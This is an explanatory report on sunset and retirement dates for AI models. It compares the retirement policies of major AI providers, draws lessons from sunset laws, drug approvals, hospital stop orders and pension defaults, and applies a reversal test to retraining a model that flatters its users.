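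### Forcing a choice

A forced choice has no default. The board must vote either to renew the model or to withdraw it, and abstaining isn't allowed. Both options are then acts, so a biased board gives both harms the same extra weight and withdraws when:

k × pH > k × C

The k on each side cancels, leaving pH > C. The threshold is 3 whether the directors have a k of 1 or 10.

A model is always either running or not, so one of those outcomes stays in place until the board votes, which makes it difficult to force a choice. A developer can penalize indecision in another way, for example by launching no new model until the board has voted. Even when forced to choose, directors may still prefer the present state because it is familiar, misjudge p, or want the revenue.

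The two methods work well together. The board could hold a compulsory vote two months before the sunset date. The default would then take effect on that date only if the board had failed to vote.

### What AI providers promise

Most of the dates that AI providers publish at launch are minimum availability dates rather than sunset dates: the provider promises not to retire the model before then. This protects customers from losing a model too early, but after the date passes, the model still keeps running by default until someone acts to retire it.

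Anthropic publishes a "not sooner than" date for each active model and sets the retirement date later, when it deprecates the model and gives its 60 days' notice. The "not sooner than" date for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 15 October 2026, a year after its launch, and in early December the model was still active with no retirement date. Notice periods used to be longer, such as the 189 days for Claude Opus 3, but every one since December 2025 has been between 60 and 62 days. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026 but had still not set a retirement date almost six months later.

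Google has moved away from setting fixed retirement dates at launch. In May 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle*, a stable model typically launched with a retirement date. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released on 5 February 2025, was due to be retired a year later, but Google postponed this to 1 June 2026. In July 2025, Google Cloud listed 17 June 2026 as the last day for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 2 April 2026 it changed this to 16 October, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*. A revised policy then made 16 October the earliest retirement date ("not before"). Under this policy, Google Cloud announces a stable model's retirement date only after releasing the next stable version.

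Retirement dates have continued to change. On 14 September 2026, 18 days before Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was due to retire, Google postponed its retirement to 15 March 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google Cloud's announcements of the Gemini 4 launches in October and November gave no retirement dates. Extensions help customers who are not ready, but those who moved early to meet the old date did so unnecessarily. If extensions are frequent, customers may wait until the last moment to prepare.

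Microsoft, which sells access to other companies' models as well as its own, has instead moved from minimum dates to fixed ones. In July 2025 it was setting "not sooner than" dates, typically a year after launch. Under its 2026 policy, it sets a fixed retirement date at launch, normally 18 months ahead. Models close to new customers after 12 months, and Microsoft tells customers that retirement dates "aren't extendable". In June 2026, its retirement schedule gave GPT-5 18 months but GPT-5.5 only 12, and listed no end date for some models, including Grok 4 and Phi-4.

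Microsoft specifies one reason for an extension in advance. If a replacement becomes available in Microsoft's US government cloud less than 30 days before the old model is due to retire there, Microsoft postpones the retirement so that customers have both models for 30 days. Anyone can check whether that condition holds, which makes the rule hard to abuse.

Microsoft also lets many customers choose their own default. A customer with a standard deployment can have it upgrade automatically when a new default version appears, upgrade only when the old version retires, or refuse automatic upgrades, in which case the deployment stops working on the retirement date. On 31 March 2026 Microsoft moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. Until then it had not offered GPT-5.1 as a standard deployment, so customers who wanted to test it beforehand had to use another deployment type.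 Customers who pay for reserved capacity get no automatic upgrade and must switch to a new version themselves.

| Provider | Date given at launch | Minimum notice | On the retirement date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Minimum availability date | 60 days for public models | Requests fail |
| Google Cloud | Often none, or a minimum date | None stated, but new access closes a month before | Requests fail |
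| Microsoft | Fixed date for most models | 60 days | Upgrade or failure, depending on the deployment |
| OpenAI | None | 6 months for general models | Requests fail, though some customers can pay for continued access |

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also uses minimum dates. For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS promises in *Model lifecycle* an end-of-life date "no sooner than" a stated day, where one applies, and a notice period. Under its older policy, AWS let customers arrange continued access privately with the model's provider.

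Other companies can also keep selling access to a model after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3 on its own platform on 20 April 2026, but Google planned to keep serving it until 23 August. A developer that sets an end date for safety reasons therefore needs to write the date into its contracts with resellers.

Microsoft's fixed dates come closest to a true sunset date, but the company retires models to keep its catalogue current, on the same schedule whether or not they cause harm. None of these policies, including Microsoft's, sets a date for deciding, based on evidence of harm, whether to renew a model.

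### Claude Opus 3 after its retirement

A company can retire a model and still let some people use it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, announced on 30 June 2025 that it would retire the model, and did so on 5 January 2026. It kept the model available to paying subscribers and let developers apply for access through the API, the interface that lets other software use the model. Anthropic wrote in a 25 February update that it intended to grant these requests liberally.

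Anthropic wrote that it would ideally keep every model available, but that the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It chose to keep Opus 3 available first because many users and researchers valued the model's character. In a retirement interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review and post its essays without editing them.

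With partial access like this, the users most attached to a retired model can keep using it, researchers can still study it, and any harm to the model itself may be smaller. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights, as quoted by Haggstrom in *On model weight preservation*, also covers models in significant internal use. A sunset date could lead a board to let a useful model lapse by mistake, but the board could restore it from the stored weights.

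Keeping a retired model available to its most devoted users suits a model that a company retires to free capacity. It would be riskier for a model with a safety fault, because those users would continue to be harmed. A model that flatters people may be most popular with those it affects most, and VentureBeat reported that one critic of GPT-4o saw the campaign to save it as evidence of this problem. A developer could guard against this by deciding at deployment which kinds of retired model may stay partly available, since exceptions made later will tend to go to the models with the loudest supporters.

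### US government rules that stop AI by default

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, has twice told agencies to stop using AI that lacks required safeguards. For AI that affects people's rights or safety, its March 2024 memorandum gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt measures such as impact assessments and independent evaluations, or stop using the AI. OMB (2024) reports that one commenter on the draft doubted it had the legal authority to make agencies stop.

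Agencies could ask for extensions of up to a year. They had to apply by 15 October 2024, justify the request and explain how they would limit the risks, according to *OMB Memo on Federal Agency use of AI* (2024), a summary by the health technology association HIMSS. By 16 December, agencies had identified 227 uses of AI that affected rights or safety, and 206 of them (91%) had extensions, according to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. The *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* puts the number of such uses at 351 by 23 January 2025, so the share with extensions may have been lower after more agencies reported.

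The most common reasons agencies needed extensions included unfinished independent evaluations and impact assessments, so agencies were continuing to use AI without some of the evidence that a decision to continue should depend on. The extensions may still have been sensible, because OMB considered whether refusing one would interrupt critical government services and asked what agencies would do about the risks in the meantime.

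OMB replaced the memorandum on 3 April 2025, before a one-year extension could run out. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies 365 days to document safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply. This in effect moved the deadline for many systems from December 2024 to April 2026.

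Under the new memorandum, an agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement only after a written assessment finds that meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify each waiver every year. The agency must also publish a summary. The council that Vought set up to coordinate this work closes after five years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

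Some agencies stopped some uses of AI when the deadline came, according to *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, a report by the government technology news site FedScoop, which contacted 28 agencies. The Department of Labor had paused or discontinued every non-compliant use. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported safeguards for 90 high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA had removed non-compliant uses but had not finished an independent review of its one remaining high-impact use.

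The rule had less effect elsewhere. The Environmental Protection Agency still had a deployed high-impact use that did not meet every requirement. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted updated inventories nor answered FedScoop's questions, so the public could not tell whether they had complied.

Few agencies used waivers, and some changed the classification instead. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system as no longer high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two Microsoft Copilot tools, which freed all three from the requirements. These decisions may have been correct, since office software is seldom used to decide anyone's rights. But an agency that wants to keep a system has a reason to reclassify it when a waiver takes more work and brings more scrutiny. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised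 that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, as reported in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

OMB's rules were only partly enforced, and their design helps to explain why. They required agencies to stop non-compliant AI, but by default the software kept running until an agency switched it off. When a Microsoft model reaches its retirement date, by contrast, requests to it fail even if the customer has forgotten the date. A regulator that wants a sunset date to take effect automatically would need a similar mechanism, such as an operating licence that the supplier must check before providing service. It would also need to plan for essential services that cannot safely stop overnight.

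### Signs that a sunset date is failing

A high renewal rate is a warning sign but not proof of a problem, since most models may deserve another term. A better check is to ask the directors, before each review, what finding would lead them to let the model's term expire. The review has become a formality if they cannot name one, or if they approve a renewal based on last year's safety tests.

Silent extensions are harder to spot. A company may miss the review and keep the model running "for now", or replace a fixed end date with the earliest date the model could be withdrawn. Google announced its changes, so customers could at least see them. A developer can make silent extensions difficult by requiring a named person to sign each extension, with a reason and a new date, and by having the serving system enforce the date.

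If notice is too short, customers have to rush their migration. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for general models unless safety or compliance requires less, but on 14 October 2026 it gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice. Microsoft names an official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because an earlier choice might be out of date by then. Customers may also have to replace several models at once. Microsoft's June schedule had versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini retiring in the first 16 days of October 2026. A developer can spread out retirement dates or stage them by type of user. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT use in February 2026 but let business customers keep it inside their custom chatbots until 3 April.

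The most dangerous failure is to leave a harmful model in service because it will retire anyway. Suppose a fault does 4 units of harm a year and the model has nine months left, so waiting would cause 3 units of harm. Withdrawing the model now would cause a loss of 3 units, but 2.5 of those would be lost even if it retired on schedule. Acting early adds only 0.5, which a board with k = 2 would count as 1, so the board should withdraw the model now. A board that compared the harm with the full loss of 3 units would see no reason to hurry. Waiting makes sense only in the last six weeks or so, when the remaining harm falls below 0.5.

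A sunset date needs a separate procedure for emergencies. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model early, with less notice, if the model has security or compliance problems. A developer should also decide who can order a withdrawal between reviews, so that staff who discover a serious fault do not have to wait for the next review.

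## What expiry dates have done in law, medicine and pensions

AI companies have not used expiry dates for long, and few of those dates depend on evidence of harm, so the industry's record cannot yet show whether they lead to better decisions. Legislatures, drug regulators and hospitals have used expiry dates for decades. Their experience gives some idea of how often something actually ends on its expiry date, and what happens when people still need it.

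### Sunset laws and occupational licences

A sunset law closes a government agency or programme on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue it. Officials usually review the programme first and recommend whether to keep it. About 36 US states have passed such laws since the 1970s (Thornton and Timmons, *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, 2015). The laws often cover occupational licences, which people need to work in trades such as barbering.

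Thornton and Timmons searched state audit records and other sources covering about 40 years and found only eight cases in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation altogether. Two followed sunset reviews, both in Colorado, which stopped licensing funeral directors in 1981 and egg candlers (who inspect eggs by holding them up to a light) in 1994. Courts ended two others. Some of the eight licences covered very few people. Virginia had four licensed naturopaths, and Minnesota had fewer than 100 watchmakers. In half the cases, people soon tried to bring the licence back.

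Reviewers rarely recommended ending a licensing requirement, and when they did, legislatures usually ignored them. Hawaii's auditor advised deregulating barbers and beauty workers at least three times from the 1980s onwards, and each time the legislature voted to keep the licences. In 1982, 1992 and 2012, Maryland's reviewers recommended that the state stop licensing foresters, without success.

Thornton and Timmons attribute this mainly to lobbying. Each licensed barber could lose a lot from deregulation, while each customer would gain only a little. Lobbying therefore makes legislators willing to renew a more harmful licence than they otherwise would, much as the prospect of lost revenue influences a company.

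The reviews also took a lot of legislators' time. About half the states with sunset laws later repealed or suspended them, and many others limited how often reviews took place. Opponents can also stop an expiry date from being set. In 2013 Indiana's senate passed a bill to end the licensing of about 14 occupations over five years unless the legislature voted to retain it, but the state house never gave the bill a hearing. Sunset laws still have supporters, including Plemmons and Timmons, who recommend in *Occupational Licensing* that other states consider mandatory ones like those in Idaho, Nebraska and Ohio.

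The US Congress has treated some temporary tax breaks in much the same way. In 1981 it created a research tax credit with an end date, then extended it repeatedly, sometimes after it had lapsed, and made it permanent in 2015.

Like a company board, a legislature votes as a group on something that benefits a well-organised minority. But a licence has no successor, whereas a developer usually has a newer model to sell and so a commercial reason to withdraw the old one. The comparison is therefore closest for a model with vocal users and no replacement. Thornton and Timmons counted only licences that ended completely, and left out reviews that led a state to loosen its rules or reorganise an agency, so sunset laws may have achieved more than the two de-licensings.

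### Conditional drug approvals in Europe and the United States

Drug regulators sometimes approve a promising medicine on early evidence, on condition that the company runs a further trial to confirm that it works. In the EU, this conditional marketing authorisation lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it. In the United States, an accelerated approval has no expiry date and stands until the company gives it up or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdraws it.

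Both systems have had to deal with Blenrep, a treatment for multiple myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow) made by the British company GSK. Its confirmatory trial failed to show that it was better than an existing treatment. GSK began taking it off the US market in November 2022 at the FDA's request, according to The Pharma Letter's *Multiple myeloma drug Blenrep authorization should not be renewed, says EMA* (2023). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) did not advise against renewal until September 2023. GSK asked for a re-examination, but EMA's committee reached the same conclusion, and the European Commission refused to renew the authorisation on 23 February 2024, according to EMA's *Blenrep*. That was 15 months after the US withdrawal began, although the European system was the one with the expiry date.

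This is partly because a conditional authorisation stays valid while a renewal application is pending. The annual date guarantees a review, but the drug keeps its authorisation however long the review takes, and also while the company contests the result. A developer could make the same mistake by letting a model run past its sunset date whenever the board has not finished its review.

The US system can be much slower when a company resists. Makena, a synthetic hormone approved in February 2011, was the only drug with FDA approval for reducing the risk of premature birth. Its maker had to complete two further studies, due in 2016 and 2018, but both deadlines slipped by two years, according to RAPS, a professional body for people who work in drug regulation. Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023) reports that a larger trial in 2019 found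 that Makena helped neither mothers nor babies. The FDA proposed withdrawal on 5 October 2020 and offered the company a hearing. An expert panel backed withdrawal two years later.

| | Makena, US | Blenrep, US | Blenrep, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | February 2011 | 2020 | 2020 |
| Confirmatory trial failed | 2019 | By November 2022 | By November 2022 |
| Regulator sought removal | October 2020 | By November 2022 | September 2023 |
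| Outcome | Approval withdrawn, April 2023 | Removal began, November 2022 | Renewal refused, February 2024 |

Covis Pharma, the maker of Makena, agreed to remove the drug only in March 2023, after regulators had signalled that they would force it off the market (Fortune, 2023). The FDA withdrew its approval in April, 30 months after proposing to do so. A faulty AI model that did 4 units of harm a year would do 10 units in that time.

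The FDA has largely relied on companies to withdraw drugs voluntarily when confirmatory trials fail, according to RAPS. In these three cases, the company's willingness to cooperate seems to have mattered more than the default. A board deciding whether to withdraw a model can face similar resistance from an internal product team that asks for one more test before every withdrawal.

Between 1992 and 2022, the FDA gave accelerated approval to cancer drugs for 167 uses, according to *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*. By August 2024, 102 of these uses (61%) had full approval, 31 (19%) had been withdrawn and 34 (20%) were still pending. Half the withdrawals came within 3.83 years of accelerated approval, but a quarter took more than 7.5 years. The median time to full approval was somewhat shorter, at 3.10 years.

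In the nearest European figures, fewer than half of the cancer medicines given conditional authorisation between 2017 and 2022 had moved to standard authorisation or been withdrawn by March 2025, according to *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*. The US share was 80%, but the US sample goes back to 1992, so many of its drugs had decades to reach an outcome. The two figures therefore cannot show which system removes more unproven drugs. Annual renewal in Europe can go on for years without either outcome, since even the newest of the unresolved medicines had passed two renewal dates.

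Conditional authorisations should be reversible but in practice barely are, according to *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence*. Its main example is ataluren (Translarna), which cost more than €200,000 a year and stayed on sale after later trials had failed to show that it worked. EMA eventually recommended against renewing its authorisation, in the same round of decisions as Blenrep, according to Citeline's *Lebrikizumab Among Nine Drugs To Get EMA Nod*.

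Of the cases here, drug approval is the most similar to a safety review of a model. Experts judge technical evidence about a product that earns its maker money and that patients may depend on. Unlike a board, a regulator has the advantage of being outside the company. The evidence also tends to differ. Makena and Blenrep left the market because nobody could confirm their benefits, whereas a board reviewing a model will more often weigh evidence of a particular fault against benefits that users can see for themselves.

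A drug can be authorised again after its authorisation expires, just as a lapsed model can return to use if its developer has kept the weights. In May 2025, for example, a European Medicines Agency committee backed a new authorisation for Blenrep, whose earlier one had expired.

### Stop orders in hospitals

A stop order ends a treatment at a set time unless a doctor renews it or the patient meets criteria for continuing. Hospitals use stop orders for urinary catheters, the tubes that drain the bladder, because catheters can cause infections and staff often leave them in longer than necessary.

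Three hospitals in Ontario tested prewritten removal orders in a randomised trial of 692 patients who had received a catheter within the previous 48 hours. For about half the patients, the chart contained an order to remove the catheter if the patient did not meet certain criteria for keeping it. The others received usual care, in which the catheter stayed until someone decided to remove it.

| | Stop order | Usual care |
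|---|---|---|
| Days of inappropriate catheter use | 1.69 fewer | – |
| Total days of catheter use | 1.34 fewer | – |
| Patients with a urinary infection | 19.0% | 20.2% |
| Patients who needed the catheter back | 8.6% | 7.0% |

The stop order clearly shortened catheter use but did not clearly reduce infections, which were the main reason for wanting shorter use. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit, since the results were compatible with anything from a third fewer infections to a third more. The small difference in reinsertions could also be due to chance. When researchers pooled studies of stop orders with studies of simple reminders, infections per 1,000 days of catheter use were 52% lower, but reminders leave the default unchanged, so this figure is weak evidence for the effect of expiry alone.

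A developer's sunset dates could also take effect without achieving their purpose. If they cut the average life of a company's models from 24 months to 18, but customers moved to newer models with the same fault, nobody would be safer. The company would need to track harm to users as well as the number of models it has retired.

A more worrying problem is that an expiry date can end something people need, and antibiotics provide evidence on this. Hospitals use automatic stop orders to prevent unnecessarily long courses, which encourage resistant bacteria. In *Impact of Four-Day Automatic-Stop Orders on the Duration of Antibiotic Treatment* (2025), Oliver, Quinn and colleagues compared 362 patients before and after a community hospital introduced a four-day stop order. The median course fell from 6.2 days to 5, and they saw no sign of harm. But the policy exempted infections where an interruption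 would be most dangerous, such as meningitis and bloodstream infections.

In 2017, three academic hospitals removed a rule that automatically stopped antibiotic orders after seven days. Antibiotic use rose by about 6%, from a monthly median of 644.5 days of treatment per 1,000 patient days to 686.2, according to *Impact of Removal of Automatic 7-Day Stop Orders for Inpatient Antimicrobials* (2020). The increase may have had other causes, since an analysis that allowed for existing trends found no significant jump when the rule ended. The researchers also reviewed the charts of 150 patients from each period. Nine patients had missed a total of 17 days of treatment by mistake while the rule was in force, and none had after it was removed. The mistakes happened even though the hospitals had a dashboard for catching missed doses.

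Mistaken stops can be serious. Dutcher, Yeager and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing an intervention to improve the safety of automatic stop orders*, cite an earlier report of six such stops in one year at a single institution. Four of the patients affected stayed in hospital longer, and the interruption may have contributed to one death.

Dutcher and colleagues tested a safeguard against antibiotics being stopped by mistake at three University of Pennsylvania hospitals. When an antibiotic order expired, it immediately appeared on a dashboard, and a pharmacist checked the patient's notes to see whether the doctor had meant to stop the drug. Over 13 months the pharmacists contacted doctors about 401 expired orders. The doctors reordered the drug in 295 cases, including 52 of the 59 that involved the most dangerous infections, such as sepsis. Each contact took five to ten minutes, so all 401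 took at most about 67 hours. The hospitals also encouraged doctors to use a 90-day order for patients on long-term preventive antibiotics. Missed doses of one common preventive drug fell from 8.4% to 6.2%.

A company could use a similar check to decide whether expiry dates are worthwhile for its minor deployments. Suppose it runs 100 internal tools on old models. Expiry ends 20 that nobody needs, saving 1 unit each, and interrupts 6 that staff still rely on, which is about the rate of mistakes in the 150 hospital charts. If each interruption loses the company 4 units, expiry saves 20 units and loses 24, for a net loss of 4. If someone reviews every lapse the same day and this cuts the loss per interruption to 1 unit, the company gains 14 units overall, minus the reviewer's time.

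Doctors may also get used to renewing. In June 2017 the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto introduced a 72-hour stop date for two powerful antibiotics, and the share of courses lasting longer than that fell from 44% to 38%. Dash, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term Impact of Automatic Stop Orders on Prolonged Broad Spectrum Antimicrobial therapy* that the improvement did not last. Between 2018 and 2024, 63% of courses of one drug and 35% of the other ran past 72 hours.

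Many of the long courses may have been necessary, even though the pattern looks like habitual renewal. When the researchers checked prescriptions from 2021 to 2023, they classed about nine in ten as appropriate. However, a long course counted as appropriate if the hospital's own specialists had approved it, so the measure could not easily detect specialists who approved too much. A board that judges its renewals by whether the right committee signed them would have the same problem. Results elsewhere are also mixed. Public Health Ontario, a provincial health agency, lists a study of hospital pneumonia that found no significant change in treatment length after a stop-date policy ended.

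Unlike decisions about a major model, hospital orders are frequent and small, and a doctor can reverse one within minutes. So they are a better guide to decisions about internal tools and little-used versions than to decisions about a model that thousands of companies have built products on.

### Decisions made just before a deadline

A sunset date is also a deadline for whoever decides on renewal, and time pressure could make that decision worse. The main evidence comes from the FDA, which since 1992 has collected fees from drug companies in return for reviewing new drugs quickly. It promises to decide on 90% of applications within a set period (ten months for most drugs by the late 1990s) and risks losing funds if it misses the target.

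In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline, compared with 3% of other drugs, were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black box" warning, the most prominent safety warning on a US drug label. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

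Carpenter acknowledged some errors and published new figures that July. Severe problems followed 15% of 88 approvals near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few corrections would change the rates noticeably. If three of the 13 were mistakes, the first rate would drop from 15% to 11%.

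The two sides also disagreed about which drugs belonged in which group. A senior FDA official said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, but the share was only 28% in Carpenter's revised figures.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) covered more years and found that deadlines strongly affected when drugs were approved. For urgent drugs with a six-month deadline, the approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it fell steeply after the deadline. There was no such peak before deadlines were introduced. Among drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suggested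 that deadlines do the most harm to the final stage of a review, when officials settle the wording of the label and the plan for managing risks.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the safety result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so both sides had a stake in the outcome.

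Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that regulators rush to approve drugs before the end of a month, before national holidays and in December. Across the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than double the share expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in these periods had more reported adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. No rule required a decision by New Year, so the pattern suggests that people hurry to meet informal targets as well as formal deadlines. These findings do not prove that hurrying caused the harm, because drugs left until December may differ from the rest.

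There is strong evidence that deadlines bunch decisions together, and suggestive but disputed evidence that they make drugs less safe. A board that rushes a review will most likely renew the model on little evidence, particularly if a lapse would cost the product team revenue. The board can reduce the pressure by commissioning safety tests well before the vote and not scheduling every model's review for the end of the financial year.

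### Automatic pension saving over several years

Pension defaults start or increase something instead of ending it, but they are especially useful as evidence because researchers have followed very large numbers of people for years. Under automatic enrolment, employees pay into a pension unless they opt out. Under auto-escalation, their contributions also rise on set dates unless they object. Early studies found large effects in the first year, and governments in several countries adopted automatic enrolment.

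*Smaller than We Thought* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine US firms that introduced automatic enrolment, auto-escalation or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income and auto-escalation by 0.2% (0.3% in an earlier version of the paper). Across all nine firms, an estimate based on first-year results and earlier assumptions would have been 2.6% of income, compared with the full estimate of 0.6%.

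Several things reduced the early gains. Employees who were not automatically enrolled tended to raise their contributions later on their own. Many people left their jobs before they were entitled to all of their employer's contributions, and departing employees cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. At the five firms with auto-escalation, only 40% of employees accepted the first automatic increase. Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger group of 21 plans, although plans run by the investment company Vanguard had higher and steadier acceptance.

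| Scheduled increase | Accepted in the 21 plans | Accepted in Vanguard plans |
|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 63% |
| Second | 36% | 63% |
| Third | 29% | 60% |

Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, used data from more than 100 US plans and a representative British survey. As in earlier research, automatic enrolment raised saving substantially after 12 months, but the gains were only modest after 36 months. It also made saving less unequal.

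The catch-up by other employees is the most useful finding for a developer because it shows that a default's benefit should be measured against what people would have done without it. Suppose a model has a fault that does 4 units of harm a year, and a sunset date removes the model after 12 months. If the company would otherwise have run it for five years, the date prevents 16 units of harm. If the company would have retired it after 18 months to free capacity, the date prevents only 2. Developers replace models quickly, so the second case may be more common. Most of the benefit of sunset dates would then come from removing older versions that customers are reluctant to leave.

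Individual savers are otherwise a weak guide to how a committee will behave. A saver can follow a default by never opening a letter, but a board has an agenda and staff who remind it of the date, so it is less likely to let a model lapse through forgetfulness. Choukhmane could explain savers' behaviour with a switching cost of about $250, representing the trouble of changing a contribution. An amount that small would hardly affect a company deciding about a product worth millions. Savers also bear the consequences of their choices and seldom have to justify them, whereas directors decide for users and may have to explain themselves to customers, shareholders or a regulator.

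These differences do not all have the same effect. Directors are less likely than savers to miss a date, but they are also under more pressure to renew. A developer therefore cannot use a first-year result from pensions to predict how many models its board will let lapse, and even a reliable first-year result might not hold at the third renewal.

### When expiry changes the outcome

Expiry had its clearest effect in the catheter trial, where conditions were unusually favourable. The chart already contained the order to remove the catheter and the criteria for making an exception. Staff had little to gain by leaving the catheter in and could put it back if removal proved to be a mistake.

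Renewal became routine where an expiry date led only to another discussion. European drugs keep their authorisation while officials consider a renewal, and state legislatures could keep a licence in place with a vote that pleased its holders and few other people noticed. Both arrangements continued even when evidence was missing. A company that wants its sunset date to work should therefore decide in advance that an unfinished safety review counts against renewal, and that requesting more time does not keep the model running.

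Automatic expiry without a vote would be reckless for a model that supports an essential service, because a missed review could cut people off, just as a forgotten antibiotic order did. The board should have to vote on such a model well before its expiry date, and someone should be responsible for checking each lapse and have the authority to restore service the same day. Automatic expiry is better suited to internal tools and old versions with few users, where a mistaken stop is easy to reverse and a forgotten model might otherwise run for years.

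## Asking the question in reverse

A compulsory vote makes directors decide, but they may still favour a model simply because it is already running. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a check for that preference. They were writing about whether to raise human intelligence by genetic engineering, but thought the check could apply to any proposed change in a continuous quantity.

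### The reversal test

Many people believe that raising human intelligence would do more harm than good, even if the method were safe. Bostrom and Ord asked whether lowering it would be good instead. Most people who reject the increase would presumably reject the decrease too. They are then committed to the view that the present level of intelligence is better than any level slightly above or below it. The general procedure has four steps:

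1. Someone proposes changing a quantity, and others object that the results would be bad overall.
2. The objectors consider a change to the same quantity in the opposite direction.
3. If they reject that as well, they explain why the present value is better than the values on either side.
4. If they have no good explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning depends on the idea of a local optimum, a value that is better than the values just above and below it. On a graph of how good each value is, the local optima are the peaks. A curve usually has only a few peaks, and from almost any other point a small step in one direction is an improvement, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were at a peak, unless something had put it there.

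Retraining often changes a continuous quantity, such as how readily a chatbot agrees with its users. Suppose a chatbot accepts 20% of users' mistaken claims. Staff propose retraining it to accept 15%, and the board refuses because users would find it argumentative. The reversed questions are:

- "Would users be better off if the model accepted 25% of their mistaken claims instead of 20%?"
- "If not, why is 20% better for them than both 15% and 25%?"

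As a model becomes more agreeable, it flatters more people who are wrong and contradicts fewer who are right. In this invented example, a model that accepts a% of mistaken claims does a²/100 units of harm a year through flattery and (50 − a)²/300 through needless contradiction.

| Mistaken claims accepted | Harm from flattery | Harm from needless contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
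| 10% | 1.00 | 5.33 | 6.33 |
| 15% | 2.25 | 4.08 | 6.33 |
| 20% (present) | 4.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| 25% | 6.25 | 2.08 | 8.33 |

A board that rejects both 15% and 25% is right to reject 25% but wrong to reject 15%, which would reduce total harm by 0.67 units a year. Total harm is lowest at 12.5%, where it is 6.25 units a year.

Staff should ask about small steps of equal size. If they had proposed 0%, the board could have been right to reject both 0% and 25%, since each is worse than the present 20%, even though 20% is not the best value. Bostrom and Ord acknowledged that the test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak.

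The same reasoning can expose action bias. A company that wants to be seen responding to criticism might approve a change from 20% to 15%, but it might also have approved a change to 25% if another team had proposed that instead. Both changes could be improvements only if 20% were worse than the values on either side, which would be as much of a coincidence as 20% being better than both.

### Good answers to the test

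People who reject change in both directions are sometimes right, and Bostrom and Ord considered several reasons they could give. One is that something has already pushed the quantity to a good value. For example, evolution would have selected against hearts that were much too big or too small for the body, so the present ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to the best.

Bostrom and Ord found the argument from evolution less convincing for intelligence, because modern life makes different demands from life on the savanna, and because evolution favours reproduction rather than a good life. A developer that has tuned a model through many rounds of testing can make a similar argument, with similar weaknesses. Users' needs may have changed since the tests, and the tests may have rewarded the wrong thing. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to users' long-term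 satisfaction, which suggests that its earlier tuning had missed something users needed.

Transition costs are another good answer. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but the United States could reasonably decide that converting isn't worth it. Bostrom and Ord also imagined making everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people's present heights, so the change would be disruptive and have no obvious benefit. Similarly, changing a model in either direction may break software that customers have built around its behavior.

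But transition costs are easy to overstate. In the example above, moving to 15% saves 0.67 units a year, which recovers a one-off retraining cost of 1 unit in 18 months.

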